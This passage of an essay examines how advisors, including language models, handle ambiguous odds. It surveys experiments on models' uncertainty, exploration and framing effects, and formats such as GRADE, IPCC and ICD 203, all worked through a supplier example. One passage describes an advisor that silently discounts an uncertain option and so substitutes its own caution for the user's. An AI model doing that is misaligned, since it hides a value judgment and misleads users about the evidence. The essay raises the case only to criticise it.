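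Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model, because its predictions depend jointly on u, φ and μ, none of which they could observe. They could only put an upper limit on how well it might do. Expected utility gave 28.6% of people a score above 0.9, and using the better of the two tested alternatives for each person raised this to 50.0%. The broadest class of models, which includes the smooth one, reached 68.2%, so the smooth model may explain some of the difference. The experiment also does not show whether anyone's attitude is reasonable, because it recorded people's choices, not what they would defend on reflection.

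### Whose attitude should count

The advisor usually knows more than the user about how likely B is to be good, but not about how much the user should mind unknown odds. People differ so much on this that no single discount would suit them all. An advisor that lowers B from 65% to 55% without saying so, and then recommends A, has replaced the user's attitude toward unknown odds with its own. Later tests of language models' choices show that they can have such attitudes. The user would take the 55% for a forecast, and a user who also dislikes unknown odds might discount it a second time.

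Maxmin makes this substitution hard to detect. Klibanoff and colleagues object that its set of priors combines a person's beliefs with their caution, so a wider set could mean either less information or more caution. For example, a buyer who puts the chance that B is good between 45% and 55% and assumes the worst values B at 0.625. So does a buyer who rules nothing out but gives the worst case a weight (α) of 0.55. If an advisor reports only the 0.625, or only a worst case, the user can't tell which part is evidence. An advisor would do better to use the smooth model, supplying the beliefs (μ) and letting the user supply the attitude toward ambiguity (φ).

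Ignoring ambiguity aversion can also override the user's preferences. Ellsberg wrote that Savage's approach gives people who deliberately break its axioms "bad advice" by their own standards. An advisor that names only B because 65% is more than 60% gives such a person no chance to object.

Few users could describe their φ, but the advisor can explain the tradeoff and let them choose. B delivers 5 more orders in a hundred on average, but its true rate is either 40% or 90%. Choosing A avoids that uncertainty but gives up those 5 orders. If the advisor has to recommend one supplier without asking, expected value is the better default, because a user who sees the two possible rates can still discount B for the uncertainty, but wouldn't know to undo a discount the advisor had already applied.

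The health official's case is harder, because the official is the user but the newborns bear the consequences. An official who dislikes unknown odds might reject a vaccine that would save lives on average. The advisor can't decide whose caution should govern that choice, but it can report the expected deaths with and without the vaccine, before any discount for unknown odds. The official then has to justify the caution openly.

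## How language models choose and advise when little is known

So far, the advisor's beliefs about B have been given as two possible on-time rates, each with a probability of 50%. A language model has no such list to look up, so someone has to estimate its uncertainty from what it writes or from its internal activity, and then check whether its choices and advice follow from that uncertainty.

### Estimating a model's uncertainty

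The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability or a confidence rating. This works with any model and almost any question, but the answer is only more generated text, and irrelevant details can change it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models how likely an event was, such as a particular student dropping out. They then asked again with the same evidence but added the payoffs of acting or not acting, which have no bearing on whether the student will drop out. When the models answered directly, their stated probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation between answers would explain. If the buyer's mention of how much a late delivery would hurt moved the probability that B is good by 20 points, B's expected rate would move by 10 points, twice the gap between the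 suppliers.

Stated confidence can also be uninformative. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the stated confidence of eight open models on 2,000 trivia questions. One of them, Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, had a calibrated confidence of 0.516 on every question. For deciding which questions to pass to another model, a rule based on each model's average accuracy did at least as well as one based on its confidence in each answer.

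A designer can also read the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next word. For multiple-choice questions, You and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the four answer labels with one number per model, fitted on 1,000 questions with known answers. On 2,291 other questions, confidence then differed from accuracy by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. But this method needs a short list of possible answers and, for the rescaling, questions with known answers, which the buyer doesn't have for new suppliers. Some companies also don't reveal these probabilities.

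Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it measures only how much the answers to one prompt vary. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 choose between a safe and a risky option, for instance between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the options were worded as gains, the model chose the safe one in all 120 runs. When the same outcomes were worded as losses, it chose the safe one in 38% of runs. Repeating only the first wording would have shown perfect agreement, which could be mistaken for certainty. Repeated questions are therefore more informative if the designer also changes the wording and the order of the options.

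Ensembles compare the answers of several models. Young's proof that separately trained networks can converge on one answer while the real uncertainty stays the same is one reason to distrust their agreement. Few organizations can afford to train several large language models, so the practical substitute is to compare models from different companies. These models learned from much of the same text and can share a bias. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by having each recommend one of ten products with identical listed facts. All three recommended the only real brand on the list in all 670 trials. Their agreement shows that they all recognized the brand, which is weak evidence that its product is better.

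Finally, a *probe* is a small program that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer will be correct. It may detect doubt that the model's text leaves out. But it learns from questions with known answers, so it may be unreliable for an unfamiliar choice, and the signal it detects may not influence what the model does. Researchers can test for influence by copying internal activity from one prompt into another. You et al. did this with prompts that differed in the cost of getting help or in how they described it. In 18 of 36 comparisons, copying in either direction shifted the model's decision as predicted. This shows that the internal activity affects the decision, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

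Apart from ensembles, these methods usually give one number per question, which cannot distinguish B from the supplier with a long record of delivering exactly 55% on time. A designer could also ask the model what on-time rate it would expect after one punctual delivery, and what rate after one late delivery. For B the correct answers are 66% and 41%. The gap of 25 points equals the epistemic share of B's variance, and for the supplier with the long record the gap is zero. The two answers, weighted by the probability of each outcome, should also average 55%.

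### Unknown urns

Most experiments on how models handle uncertainty have the model choose for itself, with a notional prize. An advisor chooses for someone else, so its own preference for known or unknown odds shouldn't count. These experiments therefore bear on advice only indirectly, by revealing tendencies that might carry over.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on a version of Ellsberg's urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown ratio. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn, and the researchers varied the size of the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral, but its choices mostly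 depended on the order of the options.

The preference for the urn with known odds doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of risk. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred that urn, but when it could reason before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value rose above the sure sum.

This design can't measure how strong the preference is. If red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, the expected values are equal, so choosing the known urn doesn't lower the expected value. A model would therefore choose the known urn every time whether it was willing to give up one cent or half the prize for known odds. Ellsberg's acquaintances still preferred the known urn when it had only 49 red balls, but Tak and colleagues didn't run a similar test. Red was also always the winning color, so a model that suspected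 the unknown urn held few red balls would choose the known one under ordinary expected utility. Ellsberg excluded this possibility by asking about both colors.

There seem to be no comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) included an Ellsberg question among six about preferences, but tested models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Across all six, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measured how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility when betting on Ellsberg-style urns. The method assumes that the chooser has a single set of probabilities, so, as Helzner points out, it cannot test for ambiguity aversion.

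Even a very slight preference for known odds could lead to bad advice when more orders will follow. Suppose A is unavailable and the buyer must choose between B and the supplier with the 55% record. For one order they are equally good, so it doesn't matter if the advisor always names the known one. For ten orders, a buyer who tries B once and then commits to one supplier can expect about 6.06 units, compared with 5.50 from the known supplier. If the advisor treated the choice as a tie and broke it in favor of known odds, the buyer would expect to receive over half a unit less.

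### Trying options and giving up on them

A buyer with ten orders also needs an advisor that will suggest trying B. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested whether models explore when they choose for themselves. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 played a game with two planets, X and Y, each with a fixed but unknown probability of yielding gold. In every setting, each model played 200 games of 100 rounds and answered with a single letter.

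When both planets gave gold 25% of the time and the randomness in the models' answers was lowest, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. After a round without gold, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. Sticking to one planet did not reduce the gold they could expect, because the planets were equally good, but only trying both planets could have shown this.

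When X yielded gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models did well. In favorable settings they found gold in about 73 or 74 rounds, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. But the models nearly always started with X, so their reluctance to switch helped them. A setting where Y was better would have been more revealing, because that is the buyer's position if B is good and the buyer has always used A. The models also had no room to reason because they answered with a single letter, and Wang and colleagues present the effects on advice only as a hypothesis.

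Training improves language models' average results, though it can make them more likely to abandon the best option early. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems with five options and 50 rounds. Some versions learned to copy the calculations of an upper-confidence-bound program, and others learned by trial and error from various rewards, including one for making the same choice as that program. On average, the trained models had about as little regret as upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, even in games six times as long as those used in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to drop the best option early and never return to it. Some models trained to imitate the upper-confidence-bound program did better than it by exploring less.

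Dropping an option early can be the right choice. The best plan for ten orders drops B if its first delivery is late, even though a good B would be late one time in five. But if a thousand orders remain, the buyer should test B again, because B still has a 22% chance of being good. That makes the possible gain worth about 44 units on average, far more than a few trial orders would cost. So whether a model gives up too soon depends on how many decisions remain, and average regret over short games may not reveal when it does.

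### Acting on stated probabilities

For a single order, an advisor should recommend B only if it estimates at least a 60% chance that B is good. An advisor that gives a 50% chance and recommends B is inconsistent, whether or not B is good.

Yamin and colleagues tested for this kind of contradiction in decisions with two actions and two possible errors. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event is at least

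cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

In the student example, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. The researchers used 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and described the same costs in eight ways, for example as insurance, a bet or a trade. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same answer. Reasoning step by step reduced this share to 5–8% for three of the larger models.

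All six models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. Yamin and colleagues say that earlier evaluations found frontier models imperfect but fairly coherent, so the high error rates probably don't apply to the leading chatbots. But they matter to organizations that run small models on their own computers to save money or protect data.

The researchers then trained each model on the probability it had stated before seeing any payoffs and the action that this probability implied. After this training, three of the models contradicted their stated probability less than 2% of the time when they answered step by step and the payoffs were described in familiar ways. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions when training had left out the whole type of payoff being tested. The training aimed to make a model's decisions consistent with its own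 beliefs, so it could not correct a mistaken belief about the student.

Training did teach the models to notice missing information. When the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, the untrained models, answering directly, identified what was missing (or that nothing was) in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. But models that learned to spot gaps were worse at deciding complete cases than models trained only to decide. Five of the six models did best when one version checked whether the information was complete and another made the decision.

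Users often describe uncertainty in words, which is another source of inconsistency. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability each model attached to words such as "likely" and "doubtful". They then replaced the numbers in a series of lotteries with the closest words. The models' choices became less consistent, although the words stood for roughly the same odds. Imperfect matches between words and numbers may explain part of the change, but a buyer who calls B "probably fine" may well get different advice from one who says "70%".

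### Asking for help and for facts

Noticing a gap in its knowledge helps a model only if it then asks a question whose expected benefit outweighs the penalty for asking. In the main experiment by You and colleagues, seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or pass it to an expert whose accuracy they were told. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, but models lost points if they waited for the expert. At the largest penalty, 1.5 points, consulting the expert could score at most −0.5 points, while answering wrongly without the expert scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions. In a wider test of 46 models from nine developers, 16 did so more than half the time.

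The models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they did so. When consulting was free and the stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the best policy would have increased the share of questions sent to the expert by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

The models could read the numbers but often failed to combine them. In a separate task that gave them the accuracies and the cost, they picked the better action 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the same action. When the researchers also supplied the expected score of each action, the models picked the better one 83% to nearly 100% of the time. However, adding such scores to real questions made the models' own answers less accurate. Leaving the answers alone and having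 a separate program choose between the model and the expert worked better, gaining 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made the arithmetic harder.

In that experiment the points belonged to the model. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to advice with a test called Ask2Decide, in which a model makes plans for a person, such as a timetable for drivers or nurses. The person knows facts that are missing from the records, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. A program calculates which of these facts would change the best plan. Many of them are paired with a similar fact that wouldn't change it, such as a deadline that another vehicle would meet anyway.

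A fact can affect the result of a decision without being worth asking about. In one task, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers a sweet factory's best possible profit but doesn't change its best recipe. Learning the price of maltose does change the recipe, so that price is worth asking about. Tang and colleagues measure a fact's importance by how badly the safest plan could turn out without knowing the fact. Unlike the value of information, this measure ignores how likely the fact is to be true.

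The experiment tested four models on 43 tasks: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3. When a model had every fact from the start, its first plan was unworkable in 5% to 28% of tasks. When it had to ask for facts, this rose to 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 98% for the others. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better aimed than indiscriminate ones. On 17 larger tasks, this small preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

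The rules made asking questions harder than usual because the person answered only those about a specific object. "Is there anything else I should know?" got no useful reply. A real user would often answer that, so an advisor's true failure rates are probably lower. But a real user, like the 63-year-old retiree, may not know which facts are relevant.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person with the missing facts. When the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out only 7% of the time. Tests that rely on ordinary simulated users, possibly including REVOIR's, may therefore overestimate how much an advisor can learn from being corrected. For their main tests, Tang and colleagues used a simulated user adjusted to behave more like the people.

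### Advice on unfamiliar options

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Chandramouli and Gernand asked seven models to advise whether a person should take a proposed action, answering yes, no or uncertain. They stated the same probability either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. They found that the wording changed the answer in about a third of matched sets of prompts, mostly to or from "uncertain". An answer of "uncertain" therefore depends partly on how the user phrases the question, which makes it a poor guide to how much the model knows. Converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the effect of wording.

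More information about the options may help too, although the evidence comes from models choosing for themselves. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the difference between gain and loss wording for GPT-4.1 fell from 62 percentage points to 4 when the model could read four cards about the options. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 60 points to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to prefer the safe option, so some of the improvement may have come from their content rather than better reasoning.

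Chu and Hou's experiment with brands comes closest to testing whether advice penalizes untested options. A user described his skin and asked which product to buy, and the models always recommended the real brand when the listings were identical. When the researchers then compared the real brand with one invented brand at a time, the models recommended the invented brand half the time if its rating was only about 0.075 stars higher, or if its price was 7.3% lower. The models differed a great deal. With the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini recommended the invented brand 92% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 83% and Claude Sonnet 22%.

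The preference for a familiar name mostly matters when the options are otherwise equal, at least in two of the three models. Even then it may not be an error, because a model may have learned from other sources that the real brand is good, while it knows only the listing for the invented one. Chu and Hou argue that the models don't simply penalize unknown names, because an invented brand needed only a small advantage to be chosen, and how much it needed depended on which real brand it faced. These results rule out a large penalty but are consistent with a small one.

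The invented brands were unfamiliar, but they had as many reviews as the real brand. When the ratings were equal and the invented brand had more reviews, it was chosen about 80% of the time, even at the smallest difference in review count tested. This could be correct shrinkage or an extra deduction for thin evidence, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. *OptAgent* (2025), which used a language model to judge products in an online shop, describes cases where the model relied too heavily on reviews or on their absence, a problem for new products that suited the request. It doesn't report how often this happened.

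Unverified claims of evidence also influenced the models' choices. When Chu and Hou kept the products identical but added an invented clinical trial to the unknown brand's description, the models chose that brand 73% of the time. A new supplier could presumably influence them in the same way with impressive testimonials.

A direct test would hold expected value constant and change only the amount of evidence behind it. Researchers could ask a model to advise a buyer choosing between B and the supplier with the 55% record, first for one order and then for ten. They could then gradually raise B's expected rate until the model recommended B for the single order. The total increase would measure any discount for uncertainty in percentage points. No published study seems to have done this with a current model.

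## Ways of stating value and evidence separately

An advisor that knew everything relevant about its user could name the best option for that person without giving separate figures for value and evidence. For a buyer who will order once, knows nothing the advisor doesn't and cares only about the average result, "order from A" leads to the same choice as a page of explanation and is harder to misread.

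### When naming the best option is enough

This objection holds for that buyer, but users often know their own situation better than the advisor does. For example, they usually know how many decisions will follow, and a buyer with ten orders to place one after another does better by trying B first.

Users may also have private information. Suppose the buyer has phoned one of B's customers and learned that their last order came on time. Even a buyer who knows B's two possible rates can infer from the name "A" only that the advisor puts the chance that B is good below 60%. Given the customer's report, the buyer should switch to B if the advisor's figure is between 36% and 60% and stay with A if it is below 36%, but the name alone doesn't show which is the case.

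Attitude to risk can also reverse the choice. Suppose a buyer must place ten orders at once and will lose a contract unless at least eight arrive on time. A has a 17% chance of meeting that target. B has a 68% chance if it is good and almost none if it is poor, which averages 34%. This buyer should choose B, although B's expected on-time rate is lower.

The advisor could ask about all this, but the models that Tang and colleagues tested often failed to ask the right questions.

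The objection holds when the same option is best under every plausible answer. The supplier that delivers either 8% or 58% of orders on time is worse than A even at 58%. "Order from A" is enough however long the horizon and however many punctual orders the buyer needs, unless the buyer has evidence that the two rates are wrong. Naming one option is also reasonable when little is at stake or the user has only seconds to act. In other cases the advisor has to say more, and several professions have developed formats for this.

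### Direct and indirect uncertainty

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty, which helps in comparing these formats. *Direct* uncertainty is about the fact or number itself, and a communicator can express it as a range or a probability. *Indirect* uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind the claim, and communicators usually express it through caveats or a rating.

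One of their examples is a review of immunotherapy for cancer patients after surgery or radiotherapy. The reviewers estimated that the treatment cut the risk of dying in a given period by 6%. The direct uncertainty is the confidence interval, which runs from a 17% reduction to a 6% increase. The reviewers also rated the evidence as high quality, which means that readers can trust the interval, not that the treatment works.

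For supplier B, the direct uncertainty is whether the on-time rate is 30% or 80%, with even odds. The indirect uncertainty concerns the source of those numbers. The even odds might come from the records of 400 new suppliers in the same trade or from a hunch. B's expected rate would be 55% in both cases, but the buyer would have more reason to question the hunch.

Direct and indirect uncertainty both concern a lack of knowledge, so this distinction differs from the one between epistemic uncertainty and outcome variability. Some indirect uncertainty can also be made direct. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a method in which experts estimate how far flaws in each study could have biased its result, and analysts then widen the confidence interval to match. An advisor can likewise include some of its doubts about B in the prior. Doubts it cannot quantify, such as the possibility that B's real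 rate is 10% and not on its list, remain indirect uncertainty.

Confusing the strength of evidence with the size of an effect can mislead people badly. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it finds the evidence for each equally convincing. The category doesn't measure how much cancer each one causes. A reader who takes it as a measure of danger will conclude that bacon is as harmful as smoking.

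### Medicine: certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation

Medical guideline panels once used many grading systems that did not separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. GRADE, which a working group of health researchers has developed since 2000, grades the two separately. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) contains the rules, though a newer book is gradually replacing it.

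The certainty of the evidence is high, moderate, low or very low, and the recommendation is either strong or weak. A strong recommendation means that most patients in that situation would want the treatment and only a few would not. A weak one, which many panels now call "conditional", means that most would want it but many would not. Schünemann and colleagues add that patients facing a strong recommendation are unlikely to need a formal decision aid, whereas a weak one calls for a conversation about what the patient values. The strength grade therefore also indicates when naming the best option is enough.

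One grade can be high when the other is low. Good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for one type of advanced lung cancer extends life by a few months, but the chemotherapy is hard on patients. A panel may therefore give a weak recommendation on high-certainty evidence. For avian influenza, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir on low-certainty evidence, mostly from seasonal flu. It did so because avian flu kills many of the people it infects and there was no effective alternative.

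The second case is an exception to the rule in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. The GRADE group recognizes five kinds of exception, including life-threatening illness and treatments with an uncertain benefit but a certain harm. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* explains that in all five, a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

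GRADE therefore reports the evidence separately but also lets it affect the strength of the recommendation. A reader who sees only that a recommendation is "weak" can't tell whether the benefit is small, the evidence is thin or patients disagree about what matters. Values also affect the evidence grade, because the overall grade is the lowest among the outcomes that the panel calls critical. For example, one way of preventing infections in ventilated patients has good evidence of benefit but poor evidence on whether it leads to resistant bacteria. Its overall grade is low if the panel counts resistance as critical and high if it doesn't.

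The size of the benefit needs its own statement, and GRADE users have standard wording for it. This is part of the scheme that *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* follows:

| Certainty | Important effect | Less important effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Increases | Increases slightly |
| Moderate | Probably increases | Probably increases slightly |
| Low | May increase | May increase slightly |
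| Very low | Uncertain whether it increases | Uncertain whether it increases |

The two scales vary independently in the first three rows. The last row omits the size of the effect, so an advisor that used this wording for B might leave out the 55% just because the evidence was thin. The buyer still needs that estimate because they have to order from someone.

Panels often break the rule about strong recommendations. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies. Half of the guidelines covered emergencies, where good trials are scarce. The researchers could fit most of the low-certainty cases to one of the five exceptions, but none of the guidelines named the exception it relied on.

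In other collections of guidelines that Chong and colleagues cite, the share of strong recommendations with weak evidence ranges from 12% to over half. Panels that use systems other than GRADE can have much worse reasons for making these recommendations. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged 91 of 104 appropriate in GRADE guidelines, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine.

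One reason for the overstatement may be that panels fear readers will ignore a conditional recommendation. That fear has some basis, since some clinicians interviewed for *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* took "weak" to mean "no better than a random recommendation", though most understood "strong" correctly. Adding a sentence of explanation did not help. Other panels express strength through the verb. In the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, "clinicians should" marks a strong recommendation and "clinicians can consider" marks a conditional one.

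A GRADE panel advising on a single order would probably give a conditional recommendation for A, with low certainty. "Conditional" is accurate because many buyers should do something else, but to be useful the advice must also state the condition, which is mainly how many orders are still to come.

### Climate science: likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments and mostly makes findings, not recommendations. Its authors use two scales from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). *Likelihood* terms stand for probability ranges. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, and "unlikely" 0–33%. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea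 and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

For example, the IPCC once found that a collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents this century was "very unlikely" under the scenarios considered, with "high confidence". The first term means a probability of 10% or less, and the second rates how well supported that figure is.

Under the guidance, "about as likely as not" should also not be used to express a lack of knowledge. Authors who don't know enough to give a probability should describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead. If half of all new suppliers in the trade have turned out well, the advisor has evidence for giving B even odds. If it chose 50% because it had no idea, it should tell the buyer that, though it will still need some number to compare B with A.

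The likelihood terms are too coarse for the buyer because A's 60% and B's 55% both count as "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer exact ranges or full distributions when authors have enough information. They also expect any stated likelihood to rest on high confidence. If that requirement were applied strictly, B would have no stated probability, much as it has no estimate under the last row of the GRADE wording.

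IPCC authors do not all follow the guidance. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed contributors and found that 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. (Only 16 physical scientists answered, and people may overstate how well they follow rules.)

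People who use the two scales also let the confidence rating change how they read the likelihood term. When Kause and colleagues asked the experts which probabilities a likelihood term covered, the experts gave wider ranges if the term came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". This is an understandable reaction to weaker evidence, but under the guidance the term has the same range in both cases. If IPCC contributors read the terms this way, ordinary readers probably do too.

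Authors can at least show what their confidence rests on. The IPCC guidance asks for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding, and *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) proposes building these accounts on systematic reviews. An advisor could similarly tell the buyer which records the 50% came from.

### US intelligence: two statements in separate sentences

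Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Its likelihood scale has seven steps, including "roughly even chance" for 45–55% and "likely" for 55–80%. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

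An analyst could write, "B is roughly as likely as not to deliver on time. Our confidence in this judgment is low because B has no record." The IPCC would put both in one sentence, with the confidence in brackets. The directive also asks analysts, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would change their uncertainty. For B, that would be the result of a trial order. Neither of the other formats includes this step as directly in its wording.

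A British inquiry found that the government's 2002 public dossier on Iraq's weapons did not make the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and a US Senate committee reached a similar conclusion about the American estimate from the same year. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the loss of warnings about these limits strongly influenced public and government opinion before the war.

Readers can also merge the two parts themselves. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some officers put the chance that he was there at 30% or 40% and others at 80% or 90%. President Obama later recalled concluding that it was "basically 50–50". One overall probability may have been enough for a decision that day, but the reasons for the disagreement also mattered in deciding whether to watch the compound longer. They could show what further evidence might resolve it.

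Most intelligence reports are secret, so outsiders know less about how well analysts follow the directive than they do about guideline panels. The directive also uses words such as "likely", and Van der Bles and colleagues cite several reviews which found that people differ widely in what they take that word to mean. An advisor that has a number should therefore generally give it.

### Withholding a recommendation

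All three formats assume that the advisor should recommend something. An advisor that has very little information might do better to recommend nothing, and some professionals would prefer that. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. The clinicians imagined an AI agent that normally prescribes by itself but has passed them a case because its confidence is low. In one version, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favor any. In the other, the agent's training data contained few patients like this one.

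| What the clinician wanted to see | Several defensible drugs | Patient rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60% of the clinicians said the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches. An advisor that reported only "low confidence" would hide a difference that most of them wanted to know about.

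LaRocco and colleagues describe the first case as aleatoric uncertainty, but that seems doubtful. If the evidence doesn't favor any of the drugs, a large trial might still show that one is better. The clearer contrast is between what medicine doesn't know and what this agent doesn't know. In the second case, clinicians may well know more than the agent, which would explain why more of them wanted it to stay silent.

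These are stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system, and they don't show that patients would do better. The respondents were also experts who could prescribe without the agent. Most people who ask a chatbot about their pension or a supplier lack that expertise.

The main argument for withholding a recommendation is that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. LaRocco and colleagues think this deference does the most damage when the agent has no tested basis for its choice. Experiments on reliance could measure how much admitting ignorance reduces the danger.

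However, the user still has to decide. Schünemann and colleagues quote a US panel's remark that decision makers "do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence". They encourage panels to make weak recommendations even when certainty is low, because a doctor will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as the panel did. Similarly, if the buyer gets no advice and picks a supplier by tossing a coin, they can expect 0.575 units from a single order, compared with 0.60 from A.

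Silence therefore makes most sense when the user, or someone the user can easily reach, knows more than the advisor and might be swayed by a bad suggestion. If the user knows less, a weak recommendation with its basis stated is usually better. With silence, the user also can't tell whether the options are nearly equal or the advisor knows nothing about them. An advisor that declines to choose should at least give the reason, as Schünemann and colleagues ask of panels.

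Some choices depend so much on personal values that no single recommendation fits. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of adults with a severe inherited blood disorder. A transplant might cure them but carries a 33% risk of early death, while continued treatment means lasting illness and an uncertain future. The panel might recommend only that patient and doctor discuss the options. An advisor could do the same and still report everything it knows about both.

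GRADE panels, like NICE, can also recommend a treatment "only in research". They can do this when the evidence is too thin to decide either way, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the research is worth its cost. A trial order from B is a small version of this, except that the buyer can have good reason to prefer A for now and still want to test B.

### The supplier advice in four parts

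The three formats can include an estimate and the quality of the evidence, but they don't routinely include the value of learning more, which the buyer in the example also needs. The following wording adds it, assuming that the buyer places orders one at a time and can switch suppliers freely.

> *Best estimate.* A should deliver about 60% of your orders on time, and B about 55%. *Uncertainty.* A's figure comes from a long record. B is new, and is about equally likely to deliver 30% or 80% of orders on time. Those odds come from experience with other new suppliers, not from anything known about B. *Value of a trial.* Ordering once from B instead of A loses 0.05 units on average. It then adds about 0.035 units to each later order, because you can stay with B if the goods come on time and go back to A if they don't. *Recommendation.* A is the better choice if you need only one or two orders.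 If you need three or more, it is better to try B first. Even one report from a customer of B could change this advice, so it would help to know if you have heard from any.

The first part gives expected values, with no bonus for learning or deduction for limited evidence. The second describes the epistemic uncertainty directly, by giving B's two possible rates, and indirectly, by giving the source of the odds. The third gives the value of information for one trial, and the fourth combines that value with the horizon.

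This wording illustrates the definitions, but nobody has tested whether buyers understand it or choose better with it. Real advisors will seldom have two exact rates and a probability for each. An advisor with rougher beliefs could give a range and say what would narrow it. Many users will want something shorter, such as "Use A for one or two orders. For three or more, try B first. It is probably slightly worse, but it is untested and could be much better."

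## How people decide from displays of uncertainty

Whether buyers would choose well from such wording depends on how people use the uncertainty they are shown. Researchers have mostly studied this with bus times, weather forecasts and games, because they can work out the best choice in advance and compare it with what people choose. None of these experiments involves an AI advisor, but people will probably react similarly to one that gives them a chart, a range or a word like "likely".

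### Catching a bus

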